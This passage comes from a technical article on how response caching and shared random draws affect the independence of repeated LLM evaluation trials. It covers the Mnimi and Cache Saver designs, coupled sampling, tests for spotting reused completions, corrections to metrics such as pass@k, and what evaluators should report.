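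In the number-picking demonstration from the first section, the `Repeatable` cache has stored 131 and 561, so it returns them for every request for two numbers. If the programmer adds the `Independent` wrapper, the first request still returns 131 and 561, because the wrapper has not returned them before. The next request returns 452 and 980, which are new draws.

The wrappers can be nested. Dai and colleagues describe a guessing game in which Alice plays, then Bob, then Alice again. In each game, the player asks the model for a number from 1 to 1000, then one from 1001 to 2000, then another from 1 to 1000. The table shows what the same stored draws produce under three rules.

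| Rule | Alice's first game | Bob's game | Alice's second game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always repeat | 2, 1393, 2 | 297, 1740, 297 | 2, 1393, 2 |
| Never repeat | 2, 1393, 68 | 297, 1740, 573 | 109, 1002, 12 |
| Repeat within a game, but not between games | 2, 1393, 2 | 297, 1740, 297 | 68, 1002, 68 |

For the third rule, the programmer wraps the stored draws in `Independent` once, then adds a new `Repeatable` layer at the start of each game. The `Independent` layer supplies a new number for each game, and the `Repeatable` layer reuses it until the game ends.

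Dai and colleagues object that namespaces can't express this rule, because Cache Saver never repeats a draw within a namespace. If each game had its own namespace, Alice would get 2, 1393 and 68 in both games, so her answer would change within a game and repeat between games, which is the opposite of what the rule requires. A Cache Saver user could instead put all the games in one namespace and save each game's numbers in a variable. Dai and colleagues argue that this mixes the program's logic with the cache's and becomes hard to maintain when one component calls another. Their objection is about convenience, since both systems can produce statistically sound results.

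Mnimi also makes some mistakes easy. msv-lab recommends using a repeatable model by default and adding `Independent` wherever the program's logic needs it. An evaluator who forgets the wrapper and calls the model once per trial gets the same completion each time. Another mistake is to create a new `Independent` wrapper inside the trial loop, because each trial then starts again at the beginning of the stored list. msv-lab's example of a program that retries a task creates `Independent` once, before the loop, and `Repeatable` inside it.

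Mnimi's wrappers and Cache Saver's namespaces both identify a draw by its place in a queue. If a developer adds an extra call near the start of a program, each later call with the same prompt gets the next draw in the queue instead of its original one. The draws remain independent, but the rerun no longer matches the original. Some harnesses use repeat indices, which avoid this shift if each call keeps its own index.

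### The SpecFix study

Dai and colleagues tested Mnimi on SpecFix, the repair tool for ambiguous programming problems. SpecFix prompts a model to write 20 programs from a description and 10 tests, runs the programs on the tests, and groups those that behave the same way. If there are many groups, the description probably allows several readings. SpecFix then prompts the model for a clearer description, scores it the same way, and keeps it if the score is better. It tries this up to three times.

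The scoring uses `Repeatable`, and the requests for new descriptions use `Independent`. As a side effect, a description that scores high by chance keeps that score.

The study used GPT-4.1-mini at temperature 1 on 100 randomly chosen problems from HumanEval+, a version of the Codex problem set with more tests. It had eight runs, and the three replays each used no tokens and cost nothing. These are the other five:

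| Programs and tests per description | Source of completions | Tokens | Time waiting for the model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 and 10 | All fresh | 417,483 | 1,716 s | $1.10 |
| 40 and 10 | All fresh | 601,525 | 2,345 s | $1.68 |
| 40 and 10 | Cache from the first run, plus new draws | 301,234 | 868 s | $0.84 |
| 20 and 20 | All fresh | 496,950 | 2,235 s | $1.36 |
| 20 and 20 | Cache from the first run, plus new draws | 35,813 | 94 s | $0.11 |

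Starting from the first run's cache halved the new tokens needed to use 40 programs and cut those needed to use 20 tests by 92%. Dai and colleagues explain that the extended runs needed new tokens only for the additional programs or tests, but they may have used tokens for other prompts too. The extended run with 40 programs used 301,234 new tokens, although the fresh run with 40 programs used only 184,042 more than the fresh run with 20. A likely reason is that extra programs change the scores, which changes the descriptions SpecFix keeps and leads to prompts that are not in the cache. Each setting had only one fresh run, so chance could also explain part of the gap.

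The study measured tokens, time and cost. It didn't test whether SpecFix repaired descriptions equally well with and without the cache, so the evidence that Mnimi preserves independence again comes from its design.

Dai and colleagues also list several limits. Mnimi has to write each prompt and its settings in exactly the same form each time, or it will fail to find stored draws. The cache can grow large when a task has many different prompts, and users have to delete old entries themselves. They leave safe access by many parallel processes to future work, a gap that matters for evaluations that run hundreds of trials at once.

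### Sharing draws to compare two methods

Cache Saver gives separate experiments the same draws, partly to save money and partly to make the experiments easier to compare. Potamitis and colleagues give the example of two search methods exploring the same puzzle, one that tries every possible next step before going deeper and one that follows a single path to its end. When both reach the same partial solution, the cache gives them the same model suggestions, so neither gains an advantage by happening to get a better suggestion at that point.

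Deliberately giving two experiments the same random draws is called coupling. Its benefit follows from the formula for the variance of a difference. If A and B are the two methods' measured scores, then

Var(A − B) = Var(A) + Var(B) − 2 Cov(A, B).

Suppose two scores each have a standard error of 0.05. With independent draws, their covariance is zero and the standard error of their difference is √(0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.071. If sharing draws gives the scores a correlation of 0.8, their covariance is 0.8 × 0.05² = 0.002, and the standard error of the difference falls to √(0.005 − 2 × 0.002) = 0.032. A difference of 0.07 is about one standard error in the first case and 2.2 in the second. Independent runs would need five times as many trials to reach the same precision.

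au-clan describes such comparisons as fairer. Independent draws are also fair on average, since neither method is more likely to be lucky. Coupling reduces the part that luck plays in any one comparison.

Sharing draws leaves each score's standard error unchanged at 0.05, but the two scores are likely to be too high or too low together. This makes their average less precise, because the covariance adds to its variance. In the example, the standard error of the average rises from 0.035 with independent draws to 0.047 with shared ones.

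Coupling helps only if the analysis is paired. The evaluator subtracts one method's result from the other's for each shared draw, then calculates the standard error of those differences. Combining the two methods' separate standard errors instead still gives 0.071.

*When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (Sharma, 2025) compared paired and unpaired analyses of the same data. It simulated an economy of 100 households with and without a universal basic income, using the same 22 random seeds for both policies. The basic income changed the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by −0.039. The paired 95% interval ran from −0.052 to −0.027, which indicates a real reduction. Treating the 44 runs as independent gave an interval from −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero. For income per person, the unpaired interval was ten times as wide as the paired one.

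Coupling can also make a comparison less precise. Sharma points out that a negative correlation increases the variance of the difference. In the earlier example, a correlation of −0.2 would raise the standard error from 0.071 to 0.077, and an unpaired analysis would understate it.

In some designs, sharing draws cannot produce a negative correlation. *Cord* (2026), a paper on a different kind of text generator, compares randomly chosen decoding settings on the same prompt, using the same token-sampling randomness for all of them. Because the settings come from one distribution, favorable random numbers raise the expected result of each by the same amount. *Cord* proves that sharing therefore never increases the variance of the difference between results. At temperature zero there is no sampling randomness to share, so sharing has no effect.

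### Coupling two different models

An evaluation can couple two models by using the same random numbers to sample from both. A cache can't couple them by giving one model's completions to the other, because the second model would be scored on answers it didn't write. *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation* (Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues, 2025) studies shared random numbers with the Gumbel method described earlier, in which a seed fixes a noise value for every token. If two models give the tokens similar probabilities, the same noise usually makes them choose the same token.

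Take a true-or-false question that model A answers correctly with probability 0.6 and model B with probability 0.7. With independent draws, the difference between their scores on one trial has a variance of 0.24 + 0.21 = 0.45. With shared noise, B is right whenever A is right. The two are both right with probability 0.6, so the covariance is 0.6 − 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.18, and the variance of the difference falls to 0.45 − 0.36 = 0.09. Coupling needs one fifth as many trials here. (For answers of a single token, as Corvelo Benz and colleagues note, an evaluator could read the probabilities from the model and skip the sampling.)

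Their experiments used multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test that covers many school and university subjects, with ten seeds per question. Coupled sampling needed 40% fewer samples to compare Llama models of one billion and three billion parameters on computer science with the same error. For more similar models, the reduction reached 75%. For very different models, the correlation between scores was close to zero and coupling gave essentially no benefit.

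Coupling therefore suits comparisons between versions of one model, such as before and after a small change in training. It requires no extra computation, but both models must use the same token vocabulary. The evaluator also needs access to their token probabilities, so only the provider could use coupling on most hosted models.

Coupling leaves the expected difference in accuracy unchanged, but it can change a win rate, which evaluators use when a person or another model picks the better of two answers. In the true-or-false example, A wins 0.6 × 0.3 = 18% of independent trials and B wins 0.7 × 0.4 = 28%. With shared noise, the models tie much more often. A never wins and B wins 10% of the time, so B's lead is still ten points.

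With three or more models, the change can alter the ranking. Corvelo Benz and colleagues give an example with two prompts:

| Model | Chance of the better answer, prompts 1 and 2 | Average win rate, independent draws | Average win rate, shared noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.40 and 1.00 | 0.1545 | 0.0525 |
| 2 | 0.48 and 0.90 | 0.1568 | 0.0225 |
| 3 | 0.50 and 0.89 | 0.1623 | 0.0300 |

Model 3 ranks first with independent draws, but model 1 does with shared noise. More samples won't change this, because the two designs measure different quantities. In this example, the ranking with shared noise matches the models' average chances of giving the better answer, which are 0.70, 0.69 and 0.695 for models 1, 2 and 3. Counting each tie as half a win would remove the disagreement, because with only two possible answers, the win rate would depend only on the difference between the two models' chances.

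The effect also appeared in an experiment with 500 questions from real users and GPT-4o as the judge. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model and a compressed version of it tied for first when their draws were independent, but only the original ranked first when the models shared random numbers. *Scoring What Matters* (2026) likewise warns that the quantity pairwise judging measures can depend on the coupling. Anyone who publishes such a ranking should therefore report whether the models shared random numbers.

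### A replay is not a replication

A replay reruns an experiment from stored completions and should give exactly the same result. A replication draws new completions and tests whether the finding still holds. Replays can reveal a mistake in the code or the scoring, but they can't show that a result came from lucky draws.

Suppose two methods are equally good, but one experiment finds a difference that is significant at the 5% level. Every correct replay will show the same difference. A replication with fresh draws would find a significant difference in the same direction only about 2.5% of the time.

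Replay and replication are easily confused. msv-lab calls one of Mnimi's settings "replication mode," but it performs a replay, using only stored completions and stopping with an error if one is missing. Dai and colleagues present caching as a response to the replication crisis in computer science, in which other researchers often fail to reproduce published results. A shared cache makes it much cheaper to check how a result was calculated, but testing the result itself still requires new draws.

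A replay should also stop if the program no longer matches the recording. Bernstein's *Deterministic replay*, from the documentation of a tool for running agents, describes a store that returns recorded responses in order. If the original run received A and then B for the same request, the replay returns them in that order. A third identical request raises an error by default, which prevents an old response from being mistaken for a new one. Cache Saver would instead call the model and extend its list. This is useful for adding trials, but the results then mix recorded and new responses.

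The difference matters most after an evaluator has used the stored draws to choose a method. Suppose 27 settings are equally good and each measured score has a standard error of five points. With independent draws, the best of the 27 will score about ten points above its true value on average. If the settings share draws and their scores have a correlation of 0.8, the excess falls to about 4.5 points, because luck that affects all settings equally doesn't change their ranking. Replaying the stored draws would reproduce the remaining excess. To get an unbiased score, the evaluator has to rerun the chosen setting on draws that weren't used to choose it. With Cache Saver, this requires an empty cache, because a new namespace would return the old draws.

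## Finding reused completions and correcting the results

An evaluator may not know about every cache between the harness and the model, but a short experiment can show whether repeated requests produce new completions. It is best to run it before the evaluation, because evaluation logs often lack the information needed to tell reused completions from new ones.

### A test to run before the evaluation

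The test is a benchmark with one question, such as "Choose a random number between 1 and 1,000." The evaluator runs it twice at temperature 1 with the cache on, using the same command, gateway and other settings as the real evaluation. Each run needs at least as many repeats as the evaluation will use, because a cache that holds 20 completions shows no reuse in the first 20 requests. Sending the requests one at a time makes reuse most likely. The evaluator includes the time of the first run in the question so that it doesn't match cache entries from older tests, and keeps the wording the same in every repeat and both runs.

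The table shows the likely causes of each pattern in a test with 30 repeats.

| First run | Second run | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|
| Varied numbers | The same numbers in the same order | The cache stores each repeat separately, or both runs use the same series of seeds |
| Varied numbers | New varied numbers | Nothing reuses the completions |
| One number 30 times | The same number 30 times | The cache stores one completion, every request has the same seed, or the model strongly prefers that number |
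| One number 30 times | Another number 30 times | The cache entry expires between runs, or each run applies one new seed to all its requests |
| Varied numbers | One number 30 times | The harness looks up all the requests before storing any, and the last completion overwrites the others |
| 20 varied numbers, then repeats of them | Only numbers from the first run | The cache draws from a full pool of 20 |

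If the second run returns the same completions as the first in the same order, the repeats within each run can still be independent, but the second run adds no new trials. If every request in a run returns the same number, the provider's usage records help explain why. A charge for one request suggests a cache, while a charge for 30 means that the model ran every time, so the cause is a shared seed or the high probability the model gives that number.

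The test covers only the route its requests take. Graders, simulated users and retries may use other settings or another cache, so the evaluator has to send the same question through each of them.

### Models that prefer certain numbers

Language models are poor at choosing random numbers, so their answers to a random-number test can look cached even when no cache is in use. In *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026), a model asked for a uniformly random integer from 1 to 100 answered 42 in 78% of 200 calls. At that rate, five fresh draws would all be 42 about 29% of the time, and 20 would all be 42 about 0.7% of the time. Forbidding the most common answer doesn't solve the problem, because when the prompt ruled out 42, the model chose 37 in 52% of calls.

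In *Ask a Language Model for Lottery Numbers*, Żatuchin (2026) asked six commercial systems for six different numbers from 1 to 49, using 200 separate calls to each system. If the choices were uniform, only about one in 703 batches of 200 calls would contain a repeated set. With one wording, OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna gave the same set in 48 of 50 calls. Żatuchin lists caching as one possible cause of the repetition but did not check whether the providers cached responses.

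Ansari (2026), in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, ruled out caching as an explanation for repeated numbers by calculating each number's probability from the model's token scores instead of sampling. For a random integer from 1 to 30 at temperature 1, Google's gemma-3-4b-it gave 17 a probability of 0.997. Twenty fresh draws from that model would all be 17 about 94% of the time. Before instruction tuning (the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant), the model's most likely number had a probability of only 0.06. Tuning made the choices less uniform in all 15 pairs of models Ansari compared.

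As a control, the evaluator needs to send the same question to the model about 30 times, bypassing every cache and leaving the seed unfixed. If the control gives varied numbers and the harness gives only one, something in the harness or the gateway is removing the variation. If the control also gives only one number, the evaluator can reword the question, which can greatly change how much the answers vary, or ask for a short story instead. In Żatuchin's experiment, the most common set made up 8% of grok-4.5's answers to one prompt and 72% of its answers to another that mentioned a lottery.

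### How often separate draws match

The collision probability is the chance that two independent draws give the same completion. If completion i has probability q_i, both draws produce it with probability q_i². Adding over all possible completions gives

s = Σ_i q_i².

Identical short answers are weak evidence of copying because fresh draws can often match by chance. If one answer has probability 0.9, the chance s that two fresh draws match is at least 0.9² = 0.81. The other answers share the remaining 0.1, so they add at most 0.1² = 0.01 to s. Ten fresh draws contain 45 pairs, of which at least 36 should match on average, and all ten draws are the same about 35% of the time.

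Matches between long texts are much stronger evidence of reuse than matches between short ones, because the two draws have to agree at every token. Suppose two draws that have matched so far choose the same next token 99% of the time. They then match over ten tokens about 90% of the time, but over 500 tokens only about 0.7% of the time. At temperature zero, however, even long texts can match without a cache.

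A copy always matches the original, while a fresh draw matches with probability s, so a match multiplies the odds that one text is a copy by 1/s. Suppose the evaluator initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the second of two trials is a copy. A match raises that chance to only 12% if s = 0.81, but to 99% if s = 0.001.

The evaluator can estimate s from a control by dividing the number of matching pairs by the total number of pairs. For example, *Vibe Password Generation*, by the security company Irregular, lists the passwords Claude Opus 4.6 gave when asked for one in 50 separate conversations at temperature 0.7. One 16-character password appeared 18 times, and the 50 replies contained only 30 different passwords. In the published list, 156 of the 1,225 pairs match, so s is about 0.13. Many of the other passwords differed from the most common one by only a few characters, which suggests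 that the repeats came from a strong tendency in the model rather than from a cache.

The inverse, 1/s, is the number of equally likely completions that would give the same match rate. It is about eight for the passwords. Żatuchin used the same formula to measure how evenly each system used the 49 lottery numbers. A system that used all the numbers equally would score 49, and the six systems scored between 9.9 and 18.0.

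### Tests for finished logs

Request records are the best evidence of reuse in a finished log. Many model services attach a unique identifier to every response, and a cache that stores the whole response usually returns the original identifier too. Two trials with the same identifier therefore used the same completion, unless one request asked for several completions. In that case, the evaluator also needs each completion's position in the response to tell them apart. Different identifiers are weaker evidence that completions were sampled separately, because a gateway may create a new identifier for each reply, even a cached one.

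A hit flag, such as the `cached` field in HELM's results, shows that a completion came from a cache, but not whether two trials share it. When an indexed cache replays ten independent draws, all ten are flagged even though each trial has its own draw. A completion without the flag can still be a copy, because it may come from another cache behind the one that sets the flag.

Reused completions often arrive too quickly for a model to have generated them. In an example from DSPy, the first call took 4.38 seconds and used 241 tokens, while an identical second call took 0.0005 seconds and had an empty usage record. Some caches may store the original duration with the completion, so a copy appears as slow as the original. In that case, two trials with the same duration to the microsecond are suspicious. A `cached_tokens` field usually refers to the provider's prompt cache and is not a sign that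 the completion was reused.

The provider's bill gives a separate count of requests. If the log contains 2,000 trials but the provider charged for 200 requests with one completion each, the trials include at most 200 completions newly sampled for that evaluation.

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute and other organizations recommend using logs to check whether an evaluation worked as intended. In *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026) suggest looking for outliers in summary statistics such as token counts, which could reveal replies with no token usage. In their example, they also checked that every combination of model and evaluation had the same number of samples. Copied trials would pass that check because each copy adds a row to the log.

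Comparing texts can help when a log has no request records. Broadwater and Broadwater (2026), in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery*, collected five responses to each of 5,694 prompts and later collected 150 more in a separate run. To check that the second run had not reused responses from the first, they compared responses with the same prompt and trial number. Of 28,470 pairs, 181 were identical for a Qwen model and 11 for a Gemma model, at a temperature of 0.2. A full replay would have made every pair identical. The run identifiers and generation times also differed. This comparison would miss responses copied within a run or under a different trial number, so a complete check compares all pairs of responses to each prompt.

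Their results are further evidence that the runs were separate. The Qwen model failed at least once on 771 prompts in the first run, but seven of those prompts had no failures among the 150 later responses. If the second run had included the first five responses with their original grades, all 771 prompts would have had at least one failure.

The scores alone can also raise suspicion. With n independent trials, a question has all passes or all failures with probability

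p^n + (1 − p)^n.

For p = 0.5 and n = 10, the chance of a unanimous result is about 0.2%. Full copying raises it to 100%. But very easy and very hard questions often produce unanimous results without a cache. At p = 0.99, ten fresh trials all pass about 90% of the time. If the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, about 18% of questions are unanimous after ten trials. The 80% that Zhou and colleagues found after five runs does not prove copying, since their problems may mostly have been very easy or very hard for the models.

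Partial copying can leave a pattern in the success counts. If a cache records each of five draws exactly twice, every question has an even number of successes out of ten. With fresh draws, about half of the questions of medium difficulty should have an odd number. A flat pass@k curve is another warning sign, but it has the same cause as the unanimous questions, so it isn't separate evidence.

If these tests are inconclusive, the evaluator can send a sample of the suspicious questions twice each, bypassing all caches. If long completions rarely match in the new pairs but always match in the logs, the logged trials are probably copies.

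### Correcting the results

The correction keeps one record of each fresh draw and removes the copies. It must identify copies by their request records, not their text, because fresh draws can produce identical text. Suppose ten fresh trials produce nine identical correct answers and one wrong answer. Removing repeated text leaves one of each, so the measured accuracy falls from 90% to 50%. If a model gives the same correct answer 90% of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise, removing repeated text from ten fresh trials gives an average accuracy of about 67%.

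The next example has six trials of one question, which passed through a gateway with several separate caches.

| Trial | Response identifier | Time taken | Answer | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 4.1 s | 36 | Yes |
| 2 | A | 0.001 s | 36 | Yes |
| 3 | B | 3.8 s | 36 | Yes |
| 4 | A | 0.001 s | 36 | Yes |
| 5 | C | 4.4 s | 38 | No |
| 6 | A | 0.001 s | 36 | Yes |

Counting all six trials gives an accuracy of 5/6, or 83%, and counting each distinct text once gives 1/2, or 50%. According to the request records, only three of the trials were fresh draws (A, B and C). Two of those three are correct, so the right estimate is 2/3, or 67%. The estimate of pass^2 falls from 10/15, or 67%, with all six trials to 1/3, or 33%, with the three fresh draws.

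After removing the copies, the evaluator recomputes each metric using the number of fresh draws, m, in place of the number of trials, n, and counting only the successes among those draws as c. The pass@k estimator then applies only for k up to m. Suppose 20 trials consist of five draws recorded four times each, and one of the five is correct. The uncorrected estimate of pass@2 is 1 − 120/190 = 0.37, and the corrected one is 1 − 6/10 = 0.40. Pass@10 cannot be estimated directly from only five draws. However, the function that Chen and colleagues published returns 1 whenever there are fewer than k failures, so with five draws, no successes and k = 10, it would return 1 for a question that the model never solved.

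If some questions have fewer than k draws, the evaluator should collect more for those questions or report a smaller k for the whole benchmark. Dropping the questions would change what the benchmark measures. The evaluator should decide where to add draws based on how many are missing, not on the scores, because adding draws only to questions that failed would give those questions extra chances and raise the measured pass@k. New draws also have to come from the same model version with the same settings.

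Removing copies doesn't fully correct the score if the cache stored only some replies. In the earlier example, where the cache didn't store empty replies, five trials per question gave an average score of about 71% instead of 60%. Removing the copies and averaging the remaining draws for each question lowers the score to about 67%. This is still too high because sampling stopped for each question after the first non-empty reply. Keeping only the first draw for each question removes the bias and gives 60%.

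When agent trials share only some steps, the evaluator can similarly keep one trial from each group that shares a sampled step, choosing it by order rather than by result. If the evaluator can't tell from the log which trials share draws, it is safest to keep only the first trial of each question and report only average accuracy. This still requires the first trials to be fresh and independent of one another.

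### What to report

A reader needs four details to judge whether repeated trials were independent:

- Which response caches were active, including any gateway's, and what each cache key contained.
- Whether the harness sent seeds, and whether each repeat had a different one.
- How many fresh draws each question had, with the lowest number if it varied.
- Whether any results came from a replay, and which earlier run supplied the completions.

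A short statement can cover all four, for example: "We ran 200 questions ten times each at temperature 1 and sent no seeds. The harness cache included the repeat number in its key, and the gateway cache was off. The provider's records show 2,000 separate requests, ten per question. We later rescored the stored completions without drawing new ones."

Some papers already publish part of this information. *Spark-LLM-Eval* (2026) lists the cache hits and model calls for each run of an example evaluation. The first run made 50,000 calls and three later runs with revised metrics made none, which shows that all four scored the same completions. Broadwater and Broadwater disclose that, in a second experiment, the first five of 25 responses to each prompt came from an earlier run. They confirmed that the text and grades matched, and looked for new failures only among the other 20.

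*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for measures of uncertainty and the number of evaluation runs. A report could meet that requirement with ten runs even if nine were copies of the first. In January 2026, NIST announced a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* and invited comments on missing practices until March 31. The guide has a section on analyzing and reporting results, but the announcement doesn't mention caching.

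The most detailed request comes from NAAIMES, an international network whose members include the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan. Its *Best Practice* (July 2026) advises evaluators to run several trials per item and document the number. It also asks them to record the sampling settings, model version, provider and code version, keep full logs, and label how runs relate to one another. An evaluator who followed this advice would probably have most of the records needed to find copied completions, but the document doesn't mention response caching or ask for the number of fresh draws.

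*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) studies prompt caches on the model server, not response caches. In several configurations, prompt caching changed the course of most of the agent runs tested, probably through small numerical differences, although a changed run doesn't necessarily get a different score. The paper recommends reporting the server's cache settings, which published evaluations rarely include, along with the server software and its version and the number format of the model's weights. These details help explain differences between fresh draws, but they don't show how many fresh draws an evaluation contains.
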